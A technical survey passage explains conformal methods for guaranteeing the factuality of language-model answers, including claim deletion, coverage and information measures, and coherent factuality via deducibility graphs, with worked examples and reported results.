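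Rounding also matters at this size. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the exact expected overshoot as k/(n + 1) − (1 − α). With 25 calibration questions and a 90% target, k = 24, so the expected correctness is 24/26, or 92.3%. The answers lose some content to gain the extra 2.3 points. With nine questions and an 80% target, the overshoot is zero because 10 × 0.8 is a whole number.

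### Why whole-answer correctness is demanding

One false claim makes a whole answer incorrect. If an answer has m claims and each is true independently with probability p, the answer is correct with probability pᵐ. For an answer with 20 claims to have a 90% chance of being correct, p has to be 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.995.

| Claims in the answer | Probability each claim needs for a 90% target | Whole-answer correctness if each claim is 95% likely to be true |
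| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.979 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.990 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.995 | 36% |
| 50 | 0.998 | 8% |

The claims in a real answer are not independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, it may get the birthplace, the profession and the education wrong together. This clustering puts the same number of errors into fewer answers, so each claim can have a lower probability of being true and the target can still be met. Each of 20 claims needs a probability of only 0.9 if they are all true or all false together, and exactly 0.995 if no two errors ever occur in the same answer. Independence is therefore close to the worst case, and the probabilities needed for real answers are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

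Deletion helps by removing the claims most likely to be false and by leaving fewer claims that could be wrong. Cutting an answer from 20 claims to five lowers the required probability that each remaining claim is correct from 0.995 to 0.979. But because every answer gets the same threshold, an answer that still has many claims after deletion will tend to be wrong more often than one with few.

### Allowing some false claims

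Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a weaker target, partial entailment, in which at least a fraction a of the kept claims must be true. Let A_t(x) be the set of claims kept at threshold t. The minimum safe threshold becomes

r_a(x, y\*) = inf{t : for every j ≥ t, at least a fraction a of the claims in A_j(x) are entailed by y\*},

where an empty set of claims counts as meeting the condition. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. With probability at least 1 − α, at least a fraction a of the claims in a new answer are then true. Setting a = 1 gives back the original r.

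The upper bound no longer holds, because deleting a true claim lowers the fraction of true claims. Suppose an answer has four claims, with scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the one at 0.8 is false. With a = 0.75, the original answer passes, since three of its four claims are true. Deleting the lowest-scoring claim leaves two out of three true, and deleting the next leaves one out of two, so both shorter answers fail. The answer passes again only when the false claim is deleted too. So r_a = 0.8, the same as the ordinary r, and the relaxation doesn't help for this answer.

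That may help explain why Mohri and Hashimoto found only small gains. They set a to 0.7 for biographies, 0.9 for general questions and 0.8 for math problems. The procedure deleted only modestly fewer claims than before, even though the guarantee was considerably weaker. A 20-claim biography that meets the 0.7 condition could contain six false claims, with no indication of which they are. Later work still uses the strict version. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets a = 1, with targets of 90% and 95%.

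Another way to relax the target is to allow a fixed number of false claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, allow up to three in some of their experiments with biographies. Their claim scores did not separate true claims from false ones well enough for a stricter rule to leave much text. A count is easier to calibrate than a fraction, since deleting claims can never increase the number of false ones. However, an answer with three false claims passes whether it contains 30 claims or four. Cherian and colleagues suggest that such a rule may suit requests where errors do little harm, such as ideas for a vacation.

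A developer could also use the method from *Conformal Risk Control* to limit the average share of false claims. This guarantee is different because a limit of 10% would allow two false claims in every 20-claim answer, so every answer might contain an error. Deleting a true claim can raise the share of false claims, so the method would again need the worst-case repair.

### What exactly is promised

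The guarantee applies over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Each time, someone draws a fresh calibration set and a new question from the same source, computes q, and returns the backed-off answer. At least a fraction 1 − α of the returned answers are correct.

As with the image classifier, this average can hide large differences between kinds of question. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example in which a procedure meets a 90% target by always being right for one group of people, who make up 90% of cases, and always wrong for everyone else. A chatbot could likewise meet its target while being unreliable about obscure people, if it is reliable about famous ones. Some later methods offer guarantees for chosen groups.

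The guarantee also doesn't specify how much of the answer remains. Rubin-Toles and colleagues point out that a program could meet any target by deleting every claim from a large enough random share of answers. For a 90% target, it could return an empty answer nine times out of ten and a false one the rest of the time.

Even a sensible procedure can produce a misleading correctness rate, because empty answers count as correct. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 50 get an empty answer, 40 get a correct one and 10 get a false one. The procedure has met a 90% target, but a user who ignores the empty answers will find that 20% of the rest are false, instead of the 10% they expected.

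Guaranteeing correctness among non-empty answers is harder, because raising the threshold can empty some correct answers while leaving false ones in place. Angelopoulos proves a guarantee of this kind for classifiers that sometimes abstain. The guaranteed level is below 1 − α by an amount that depends on how far the threshold can move when one calibration case is left out.

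## How retained content is measured

The correctness guarantee doesn't limit how much of an answer a procedure may remove, so researchers measure that separately. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, seven true and three false, and a procedure cuts it to five claims, all true. The answer keeps five of its seven true claims, or 71%. The share of all claims kept is only 50%, because it also counts the three false claims that the procedure was meant to remove.

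A perfect claim score would rank every true claim above every false one, so the right threshold would delete only the three false claims and keep 70% of the total. That is the best possible result for this answer, but in an answer with no errors, 70% retention would mean that the procedure had deleted three of every ten true claims. Retention measured over all claims therefore depends partly on how accurate the original answer was.

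### Counting claims

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, study deletion in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which give the model reference documents to answer from. They use the term "power" for the average proportion of true claims that survive, which is 5/7 in the example. The false positive rate is the share of false claims that survive, here 0/3.

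Averaging the proportion of true claims kept over answers can give a different result from averaging over claims. If one answer keeps its only true claim and another keeps five of its 20 true claims, the average over answers is 62.5%, but only six of the 21 true claims remain, or 29%.

Chen and colleagues also report plain factuality, the share of answers that meet whole-answer correctness. Empty answers count as factual, so a procedure that deleted everything would score 100% on factuality and zero on power. They therefore add two measures. The non-empty rate is the share of answers that keep at least one claim, and the other measure is factuality among non-empty answers only. The three are related:

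factuality = 1 − (non-empty rate) × (1 − factuality among non-empty answers).

In the earlier example, half the answers were empty and 20% of the rest were false, so plain factuality was 90%. If the procedure emptied another quarter of all the answers and 20% of the remaining answers were still false, plain factuality would rise to 95%, although the non-empty answers would be no more accurate.

Counting claims measures lost content reasonably well when a procedure deletes claims, but fails when it makes them less specific. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England", or even with "born somewhere", leaves the number of claims unchanged, so the count shows no loss.

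### Information content

Goren and colleagues measure how much a claim conveys by how far it narrows down the possibilities. They treat "Alan Turing was born in London" as a condition, "born in London", that some people meet and others do not. Let E be the set of all entities of the same type, in this case people, and E_c the set of those that meet the condition in claim c. The information in the claim is

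I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| / log|E|,

where the bars mean the number of members. The formula comes from information theory. If every member of a set is equally likely, the uncertainty about which one is meant, called entropy, is the logarithm of the set's size. I(c) is the fraction of that uncertainty that the claim removes. A claim that is true of everyone scores 0, and a claim that is true of exactly one person scores 1.

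To get the numbers, a language model turns each claim into two counting questions, such as "How many people are there?" and "How many people were born in London?" An AI agent then looks up the counts in Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things. It lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. So

I(born in London) = 1 − log 20,313 / log 12,352,844 ≈ 0.39,

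I(born in England) = 1 − log 135,340 / log 12,352,844 ≈ 0.28.

Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the claim's information, even though nearly seven times as many people fit the vaguer claim. Information is measured on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale most of the narrowing comes from going from the whole world to England, which cuts the number of candidates by a factor of 91.

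Coverage applies this to whole answers. It is the total information in the claims of the backed-off answer, divided by the total for the original answer, after the removal of duplicate claims:

coverage = Σ I(claims after back-off) / Σ I(claims before back-off).

The formula assigns a false claim as much information as a true one of the same precision, so deleting a false claim lowers coverage. A drop in coverage can therefore reflect both the intended removal of false claims and the unwanted loss of true information, as can a drop in the plain claim count.

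#### Related claims

Adding up the information in separate claims is exact only when the conditions are independent. Suppose an answer states that Turing was born in London and that he was born in England. The sum is 0.67, but the two claims together give no more information than "born in London" alone, which scores 0.39. Deleting the England claim lowers coverage to 59%, even though the London claim entails it and the reader loses no information.

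Removing duplicates may not eliminate overlap between claims, because one claim can imply another without duplicating it. Such overlaps are easy to produce. An example in Goren and colleagues' prompt for splitting text into claims lists "has received several accolades" separately from a Golden Globe and two Emmys, which already imply it.

The measure also gives rarer facts higher scores, even when they are less important. About 45 people have been president of the United States, so "Lincoln was a US president" scores about 0.77. "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm" scores 1 if the database lists nobody else born there.

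#### Incomplete counts

Wikidata covers only a small part of humanity, but this alone has little effect on measured coverage. If it held a representative tenth of all people, the scores of all claims about people would change by the same factor, and the coverage of a biography would stay the same. Uneven gaps cause larger errors; for example, if Wikidata records only a tenth of the people who meet a particular condition, the information score of the claim that someone meets it is about 0.14 too high.

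Goren and colleagues tested the counts on 500 claims at various levels of detail. An AI agent running GPT-6 Astra with web access estimated both counts for each claim without seeing the Wikidata figures, and a human annotator did the same for 100 of them.

| | Wikidata vs. AI agent (500 claims) | Wikidata vs. human (100 claims) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information scores within 0.05 of each other | 50.6% | 50.0% |
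| Average difference, ignoring sign | 0.135 | 0.113 |
| Average difference, with sign | +0.027 | +0.005 |
| Correlation | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The typical error on one claim is about as large as the gap between "born in London" and "born in England", so the measure is unreliable for judging a single coarsening step. It is more reliable for comparing methods over thousands of claims, because the errors largely cancel out. The human's and the AI agent's estimates had a correlation of 0.9998. This is surprisingly close for rough estimates of world totals, and the two may have relied on much the same sources, so the human figures probably add little independent evidence. The test also checks only the counts, not whether readers value a claim in proportion to its information.

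#### Dates without a database

For dates, one can compute information without counting people. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, start from a window of 1,000 years and compare it with the length of time that the answer leaves open. An exact day scores 1, and an answer no narrower than the whole window scores 0. Their formula gives these values for coarser versions of Amelia Earhart's birth date:

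| Answer | Share of the information kept |
| --- | --- |
| July 24, 1897 | 100% |
| July 1897 | 73% |
| 1897 | 54% |
| The 1890s | 36% |
| The nineteenth century | 18% |

The result depends on the window. If the reader already knows the century, a 100-year window makes more sense, and "1897" then keeps only 44%. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their score treats every day in the window as equally likely and ignores how a detail's value depends on context.

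### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is meaningful only alongside a measure of error. Goren and colleagues use risk, which is the share of an answer's claims that lack support. This is more lenient than whole-answer correctness, since an answer with one false claim in 20 has a risk of just 5%. Raising the threshold generally lowers both risk and coverage, and plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. Three points come from a biography of the film director George Cukor, written by the model gpt-oss-20b:

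| Threshold | Coverage | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 69.8% |
| 75 | 68.2% | 38.2% |
| 98 | 17.9% | 16.7% |

At the middle threshold, the biography still gives Cukor's date of death as August 11, 1993, but he died in January 1983. Few people die on any given day, so this false date contributes a good deal to the 68% coverage.

The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. Joining the three points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.31. Dividing that by the coverage range of 0.82 gives an average risk of about 38%.

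In principle the area runs from zero to 100% coverage, but methods differ in the range they reach, so Goren and colleagues compare two methods only over the range that both reach. The same method can therefore have different areas in different comparisons. For biographies by GPT-5.2, their coarsening method has an area of 0.075 when they compare it with deletion and 0.035 when they compare it with a method that rewrites each doubtful claim once. Two areas can be compared only if they come from the same comparison. The area also gives equal weight to every coverage level in the range, including levels nobody would want to use.

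Small differences in coverage may be noise. Goren and colleagues had a model merge the selected claims into prose, then split the prose into claims again and recalculated the information. The total ranged from 95% to 104% of its value before merging, depending on the model. Merging shouldn't add information, and they suggest the figure above 100% came from splitting the text differently the second time.

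### Fixed weights and a utility score

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed weights instead of estimating information. Its system can keep a claim as it is (weight 1), replace it with one coarser version (0.6) or omit it (0). Retention is the average weight over all the original claims. Supported specificity is the same average, except that claims without support count as zero.

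They combine content and errors in a utility score. Each supported claim adds its weight, each omitted claim adds nothing, and each unsupported claim that stays in the answer subtracts 1 point, whether in its original or coarser form. The score is this total divided by the number of original claims. For the answer with seven true claims and three false ones, the measures compare as follows.

| What the reader gets | Claims kept | True claims kept | Weighted retention | Supported specificity | Utility |
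| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original answer | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Five of the true claims | 50% | 71% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All seven true claims | 70% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All seven, plus true coarser versions of the other three | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| No answer | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five-claim answer ranks above the original only in the utility column, and that ranking depends on the penalty for false claims. If the penalty were half a point per false claim, the original would score 0.55 and rank higher.

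Huang and colleagues give no reason for the weight of 0.6. By Ellinger and Groh's formula, this weight is a little low for coarsening a day to a month and a little high for a day to a year. The weight determines when coarsening raises the expected score. A claim with probability p of being true scores 2p − 1 on average if left unchanged. If the coarser version is certain to be true, it scores 0.6, so coarsening is better whenever p is below 0.8. With a weight of 0.9, it would be better whenever p is below 0.95.

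Their published totals are detailed enough to recompute the scores with other weights. In their largest experiment, which involved 11,705 claims, a version of the system with fixed thresholds coarsened about 2,100 claims, while a version with calibrated thresholds coarsened about 260. The calibrated version scored higher, by 0.061. With a weight of 0.9, its lead would shrink to about 0.014, and with a weight of 0.3 it would grow to about 0.108. It would stay ahead until the weight reached about 0.99. The ranking is therefore fairly robust, though the size of the improvement is not. (This holds the thresholds fixed. Calibration chose them to maximize utility at 0.6 and might have chosen others for a different weight.)

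A single score can also hide why an answer received it. Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness could make a weak system look trustworthy, and they recommend reporting retention and supported specificity alongside the share of claims in the output that have support.

### The detail the user asked for

None of the measures above accounts for the question being asked. Coarsening Turing's birthplace from "London" to "England" keeps 70% of the information. This loses nothing useful if someone asked which country he was born in, but the vaguer answer is of little use if they asked which city.

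Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, show that a measure of retained content can miss the loss of important information. They had GPT-4o write paragraph-long answers to 6,733 questions and requests, then remove the most important piece of information from each answer while changing as little else as possible. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the altered answer describes his role as a warrior and spiritual figure but never mentions the Apache.

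For questions with a single right answer, 82.6% of claims had support before the removal and 82.8% did after it. The average number of claims per answer did fall, from 22.4 to 16.9, a retention of about 76%. But that percentage would be the same if all the missing claims were background.

Wanner and colleagues instead have a model use source documents to list the facts a good answer needs and label each one "vital" or "okay". They then measure the share of vital facts that the answer contains. For single-answer questions, this share fell from 52% to 27% after the removal, a much clearer signal. For open-ended requests, it fell from 41% to 30%. They note that in a biography it isn't clear whether someone's occupation matters more than their birthplace, and they leave open where numerical importance weights should come from. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also weights the facts in a reference, by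 relevance and salience.

This kind of measure compares the answer with what it should contain, whereas retention compares it with what the model first wrote. An answer can keep all its original content and still lack a vital fact that the model never supplied, so a low score may result from gaps in the original answer rather than from the back-off.

Chen and colleagues use two measures to distinguish answers that deletion made insufficient from those that were already insufficient. Sufficient correctness is the share of answers that a judge finds contain enough correct information, according to the reference, to infer what the user wanted to know. The conditional version counts only questions where the original answer was sufficient. Suppose that 60 of 100 original answers are sufficient and 45 of those remain so after deletion. Sufficient correctness is then 45%, but the conditional figure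 is 75%, because deletion made only 15 of the 60 sufficient answers insufficient.

Chen and colleagues print a slightly different formula for the conditional version, dividing the number of sufficient answers after deletion by the number before it. The two give the same result unless deletion makes an answer sufficient. Deletion can't add information, but a judge might change its verdict once a false claim no longer contradicts a true one. If that had happened for three of the 45 answers, the conditional figure should be 42/60, or 70%, but the printed formula would still give 75%.

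Both measures depend heavily on the judge, which in these experiments is the model GPT-5 nano. Chen and colleagues compared its labels with those of two graduate students on 200 claims. The model agreed with the students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other (73.0%). But that test covered whether individual claims were true, not whether whole answers were sufficient. Sufficiency is arguably harder to judge, at least for a request such as "Tell me about Abraham Lincoln", where no particular fact is the answer and the judge must decide how much is enough. The sufficiency verdict is also yes or no, so a biography that barely passes scores the same as one with three times the detail.

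## Backing off by deleting claims

Mohri and Hashimoto back off from an answer in four steps. A language model splits the answer into claims, each claim gets a score, the procedure drops every claim that scores below the threshold, and a language model merges the remaining claims into prose. If L(x) is the original answer to question x, S splits an answer into claims, s scores a claim and M merges claims, the backed-off answer is

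F_t(x) = M({c ∈ S(L(x)) : s(c) ≥ t}),

where the quantile rule sets t.

The experiments used GPT-4 for all language tasks. Its biography of Michael Valpy, for example, described him as a Canadian journalist, author and lecturer who was born in Toronto on July 30, 1942, became known for his work at *The Globe and Mail*, and was nominated three times for the Governor General's Award. With a correctness target of 80%, the backed-off version kept his professions and his newspaper but left out the birth details and the nominations.

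### What merging may change

Assuming that merging neither adds nor removes content lets annotators judge each claim only once. The labels also don't depend on the scores. Mohri and Hashimoto finished labeling before they ran any experiments, then used the same labels to compare five ways of scoring claims. Without the assumption, they would have had to check a new batch of merged texts for each scoring method.

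Merging can add a statement without breaking the assumption, as long as the kept claims entail it. One of the math problems asks for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 correctly found that i⁵ and i⁴⁵ equal i, but it also gave i⁻²⁵ as i, when it is −i, and so reached 3i instead of i. After the procedure deleted the false claims, the merged answer gave the two correct powers and then simplified the sum to i + i⁻²⁵ + i. GPT-4 seems to have added that last line itself, although the merging prompt forbids extra reasoning. The line follows from the two kept claims, so it doesn't break the assumption, and it leaves the reader with only i⁻²⁵ to work out.

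An addition that the kept claims do not entail would be a problem, because nobody has checked it. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, object that using a language model to repair a filtered answer brings back the risk of fabricated claims that the filtering was meant to remove. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of kept claims next to the prose, so that they can check the merging. That seems sensible, though it relies on users reading both.

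### How to score a claim

Any score will meet the correctness target after calibration, but a poor one deletes many more true claims. Mohri and Hashimoto compared five scores.

| Score | How it is computed |
| --- | --- |
| Random | A random number for each claim |
| Order of appearance | The number of claims that come after this one in the answer |
| Stated confidence | GPT-4's own rating of the claim, from 0 to 1 |
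| Frequency | How many of five re-sampled answers contain the claim |
| Oracle | 1 if the annotators judged the claim true, otherwise 0 |

Random scores and the oracle serve as reference points. Suppose every answer has ten claims, exactly one of them false. With random scores, removing the false claim from 80% of answers requires deleting about 80% of all claims. The oracle could meet the same target by deleting less than 10%. It can't be used in practice because it requires knowing which claims are true, but it gives an upper limit on how well any score could do.

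Deleting claims by order of appearance is a baseline that needs no model. With a threshold of 3, it removes the last three claims of every answer. This would work well if models put their most reliable claims first, but it leaves nothing of an answer with three claims or fewer.

Stated confidence takes almost no extra compute, because GPT-4 gives it in the same response as the list of claims. The prompt defines a score of 1 as an obvious fact, such as "The earth is round", and a score of 0 as a very obscure one, such as the birthday of a person who isn't notable. The score therefore partly reflects how widely known a fact is, which is a reasonable clue to whether GPT-4 got it right.

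The frequency score takes more computation. GPT-4 answers the question five more times, at a sampling temperature of 1 so that the answers vary. It then compares the claims with each new answer and marks every claim as supported, contradicted or unrelated. Each question takes 13 calls to the model: one for the original answer, one to split it into claims, five for the new answers, five for the comparisons and one to merge the claims.

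Frequency measures how consistently the model makes a claim, so it can be low for correct claims and high for false ones. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) gives an example of each from GPT-5-mini's solutions to math problems. One solution contained 12 claims, all correct, and relied on Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. The re-sampled solutions rarely used these formulas, so key steps got a frequency of zero and the procedure deleted all 12 claims. In the other case, the model invented the false claim that "the integer represented by the input is greater than 0" and repeated it in all five re-sampled answers. The claim got the highest possible score, and the procedure kept it along with the rest of an incoherent solution.

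Later work adds learned combinations of several scores, and Chen and colleagues also try small entailment models as scorers. Mohri and Hashimoto tested a simpler variation that replaces each score with the claim's rank within its answer, divided by the number of claims. One threshold then removes roughly the same share of every answer. The amount deleted varied less from answer to answer, but the average amount rose slightly, presumably because a good answer now loses as large a share as a poor one.

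### The 2024 results on GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labeled GPT-4's claims for the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets. FActScore consists of requests for biographies, Natural Questions of real Google search queries, and MATH of competition problems, where each step of a solution counts as a claim. They ran GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, so the figures are for a much older model than those in use today.

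To measure how many claims the procedure removed, they held out one answer at a time and calibrated on the other 49. These are the approximate results with the frequency score, which did best of the practical scores:

| Dataset | Fully correct answers before | Fully correct answers after | Claims removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 25–30% | 80% | About half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | About a quarter |
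| MATH | 75% | 90% | About a tenth |

The amount of content lost differs greatly between datasets. Most of GPT-4's biographies contained at least one false or unverifiable claim, so reaching 80% correctness meant fixing more than half of them. On MATH, only about a quarter of the solutions had an error, and deleting a few claims raised correctness by 15 percentage points. Some of the removed claims were false, so the last column overstates the loss of true content.

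The sample is small, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much content is lost for a given gain in correctness. With 50 answers, a correctness rate of 75% has a standard error of about 6 points, and a gain of 15 points amounts to seven or eight answers. The spread between random splits is about 9 points, so a developer who labeled one such set and aimed for 80% could easily measure 71% or 89%.

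At the 80% target, most biographies lost about half their claims, so the procedure trimmed most answers rather than just keeping the good ones and erasing the bad ones. Some lost far more. GPT-4 wrote a full paragraph on Zelma Wilson, covering her dates, her work on solar energy, two of her buildings and her support for other women in architecture. The backed-off version is "Zelma Wilson was an American architect." A biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera lost every claim, so the reader gets a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to try a search engine.

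### When one claim depends on another

Deleting a claim can also make the claims around it unclear. GPT-4's biography of Sharad Kumar, an Indian para-athlete, stated that he was diagnosed with polio as a child and took up high jumping despite this. The procedure deleted the diagnosis, so the merged text reads "despite his condition, he pursued his passion for sports" without identifying the condition.

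Deleting claims does more damage in a chain of reasoning. In an example from Rubin-Toles and colleagues, the task is to calculate what John paid for six weeks of physical therapy, with two two-hour sessions a week at $125 an hour. Ordinary deletion leaves a solution in which he went 12 times and therefore paid 250 × 12 = $3,000. Each remaining claim is true, but the step calculating the $250 price of a session is gone, so a reader has to redo that step to follow the argument.

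Rubin-Toles and colleagues call the usual standard independent factuality, because it judges each claim without looking at the others. They propose a stricter one, coherent factuality, which applies to claims in a particular order. Given a question X and a body of accepted knowledge C_true, the sequence (y₁, …, yₙ) is coherently factual if

for every i, yᵢ is deducible from (y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), X and C_true.

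They leave "deducible" undefined on purpose. A step obvious to a mathematician may need three more lines for a schoolchild, so the annotator has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. The accepted knowledge also depends on the question. It is usually fine to assume that √2 is irrational, but not when proving it. Like the ordinary definition, this one does not require a claim to be relevant.

### A worked example

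In another of their problems, the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q) lie on a straight line, and the task is to find p + q. The model's solution has eight steps. The scores below are hypothetical frequencies, chosen to reproduce the two filtered solutions that Rubin-Toles and colleagues print.

| Step | Claim | Correct? | Depends on | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The slope is (−17 + 14)/2 = −3/2. | Yes | – | 5 |
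| 2 | The slope is also −9/(p − 2). | Yes | – | 3 |
| 3 | Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2). | Yes | 1, 2 | 4 |
| 4 | So p = 8. | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | The slope is also (q + 5)/11. | Yes | – | 5 |
| 6 | Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (q + 5)/11. | Yes | 1, 5 | 4 |
| 7 | So q = −16.5. | No | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | So p + q = −8.5. | No | 4, 7 | 1 |

The mistake is in step 7, where the model didn't subtract the 5. Multiplying both sides by 11 gives q + 5 = −16.5, so q is −21.5 and p + q is −13.5.

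Ordinary deletion with a threshold of 4 keeps steps 1, 3, 5 and 6. All four are true, so the result meets the independent standard. But step 3 sets "these" equal, and without step 2 only one slope has appeared, so the result fails the coherent standard. The version that Rubin-Toles and colleagues prefer keeps steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. It also loses a true claim, p = 8, but no remaining step relies on it, and a reader could finish the solution from there.

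### Filtering with a deducibility graph

Rubin-Toles and colleagues use a deducibility graph to find such versions automatically. Each claim is a node, and an arrow runs from one claim to another if the second relies on the first. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it relies on, directly or through other claims. In the example, the ancestors of step 4 are steps 1, 2 and 3.

The method uses an approximate graph, which records what each claim relies on, whether or not the reasoning is right. GPT-4o produces this graph from the question and the list of claims, as a grid of zeros and ones. An ideal graph would also have a node for accepted knowledge, with arrows showing exactly what follows from it. One could then keep every claim reachable from that node, without scores or calibration, but building such a graph would require knowing which claims are true.

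An approximate graph has to satisfy two conditions. Both concern closed sets of claims, meaning sets that contain all the ancestors of their members.

1. If a closed set has at least one coherently factual order, then every order that follows the arrows is coherently factual.
2. If a closed set has no coherently factual order, then no larger set containing it has one either.

The first condition means that a claim's ancestors are enough to support it. The second means that adding claims can't repair a set that contains an error, just as it can't make an incorrect answer correct under the ordinary definition.

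The filtering then works as follows. For each possible threshold, the procedure drops the claims that score too low, goes through the rest in order, and also drops any claim with a missing ancestor. (Rubin-Toles and colleagues score risk instead of confidence, but the result is the same with the signs reversed.) An answer with n claims yields at most n + 1 different versions, including the empty one. The example has only five distinct scores, so it yields six:

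| Threshold | Steps kept | Coherently factual? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 5 | None | Yes |
| 5 | 1, 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 1, 5, 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 to 7 | No |
| 1 | 1 to 8 | No |

Any threshold above 2 is safe for this question. Calibration collects this limit from every calibration question and applies the usual quantile rule.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried running ordinary deletion and then removing any claims that had lost their support. This produces coherent answers but exceeds the correctness target, because the extra pruning removes further errors after the threshold has been set. Taking the pruning into account during calibration allows a lower threshold. If the wrong final answer in step 8 had scored 4, ordinary deletion would need a threshold above 4 to remove it. With the graph, a threshold just above 2 would be enough, because step 8 loses its support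 once steps 4 and 7 are removed. This helps explain how a stricter standard can be met without deleting many more claims.

They also use the graph to adjust each claim's score, averaging the claim's own frequency with the median frequency of the claims that descend from it. A claim therefore scores higher if it leads to well-supported conclusions and lower if it leads to doubtful ones.

The new definition makes labeling harder, because whether a claim is acceptable depends on which other claims are present. In the worst case, the number of subsets to check grows exponentially with the number of claims. It takes less work to judge each claim once, assuming all its ancestors are true. Step 8 passes this test, since 8 − 16.5 is −8.5, but any closed set that contains step 8 also contains step 7, which fails. This shortcut depends on the graph being right, just as Mohri and Hashimoto's shortcut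 depends on faithful merging. If annotators judge the subsets directly, the correctness target is met even when the graphs are poor.

In a small check, all of the first ten graphs that GPT-4o produced met the two conditions, and they differed from hand-made ideal graphs by 1.8 edits on average. Graphs from the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct met the conditions in only 40% of cases and differed from the ideal graphs by 10.7 edits. GPT-4o also did poorly on long solutions, where tracking dependence would matter most. For the FActScore biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, so the method suits reasoning better than lists of facts.

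### How much survives under the stricter standard

On MATH, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reused the GPT-4 solutions and claims from Mohri and Hashimoto. They calibrated with the labels that took less work to collect and tested against direct judgments of whole subsets. Correctness stayed within the theoretical bounds. The method kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coherent factuality (80% or more, according to the abstract) and nearly 90% of them at 85% coherent factuality. Ordinary deletion missed the targets under the stricter standard because it often left steps without support.

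A plain chain, in which each step depends on all the earlier ones, can be built without a model. Filtering with a chain means cutting the solution off at the first low-scoring step. On MATH, this kept fewer claims than GPT-4o's graphs at most targets. It did better on FELM, whose reasoning problems tend to be solved in a simple sequence of steps. Correctness on FELM was slightly off target, which Rubin-Toles and colleagues attribute to possible errors in the graphs, since for that dataset they had only the labels that take less effort to produce.

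Requiring coherence sometimes removes the final answer. One problem asks for the smallest x at which the square root of (x − 3)² − (x − 8)² is a real number. Ordinary deletion skips a line of algebra but keeps the correct answer, 11/2. The coherent version keeps the algebra but stops at 5(2x − 11) ≥ 0, so someone who only wanted the number would prefer the incoherent version. Over the whole dataset, at a 90% target, both methods gave a correct final answer in 64% of their error-free outputs.

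The coherent outputs were easier for GPT-4o to check. It graded pairs of outputs, one from each method, that were equally factual but kept different claims. It misjudged 37% of the ordinary outputs and 19% of the coherent ones, mostly by reporting errors that weren't there. Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave tests with human readers to future work.

The same method kept much less content in later tests. Hittesdorf and colleagues applied it to GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 MATH problems, with about 7.3 claims per solution, and to 710 FELM problems in reasoning, math, science and world knowledge.

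| Correctness target | MATH claims kept | FELM claims kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 3.33 per solution (46%) | 68.9% |
| 95% | 1.44 per solution (20%) | 41.5% |
| 97% | 0.73 per solution (10%) | 29.5% |

This is surprising because GPT-5-mini had fewer errors to remove. Only 19% of its MATH solutions contained an error, compared with 28% for GPT-4 in the earlier experiment. The likely explanation is that the frequency score separated true from false claims less well. A stronger model may make fewer random errors, which re-sampling catches, while the errors that remain are ones it repeats. The problems and annotators also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation. But it does suggest that the 80% figure is specific to a small set of GPT-4 solutions and shouldn't be expected in general.

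*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also reports heavy losses. On a set of world-knowledge questions, the method kept 17% of the claims on average, and a substantial fraction of the answers lost all of their claims.

### Giving the filtered answer back to the model

A model can also use a partial solution to start a second attempt. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original problem together with the filtered steps and asked it to fill in the rest. They counted the new solution as correct only if all its claims and reasoning were correct. The error rate before filtering was 28%.

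| Correctness target | Error rate after coherent filtering | Error rate after ordinary deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 10% | 26% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 85% | 14% | 18.8% |

The coherent versions helped more at every target, presumably because they are easier to build on. The weak result for ordinary deletion at 95% also suggests that a second attempt does little by itself. If these results hold up, deletion would lose less content than it appears to, since the model could restore some of it. But the guarantee would not apply to the restored content, because calibration covers only the filtered steps.

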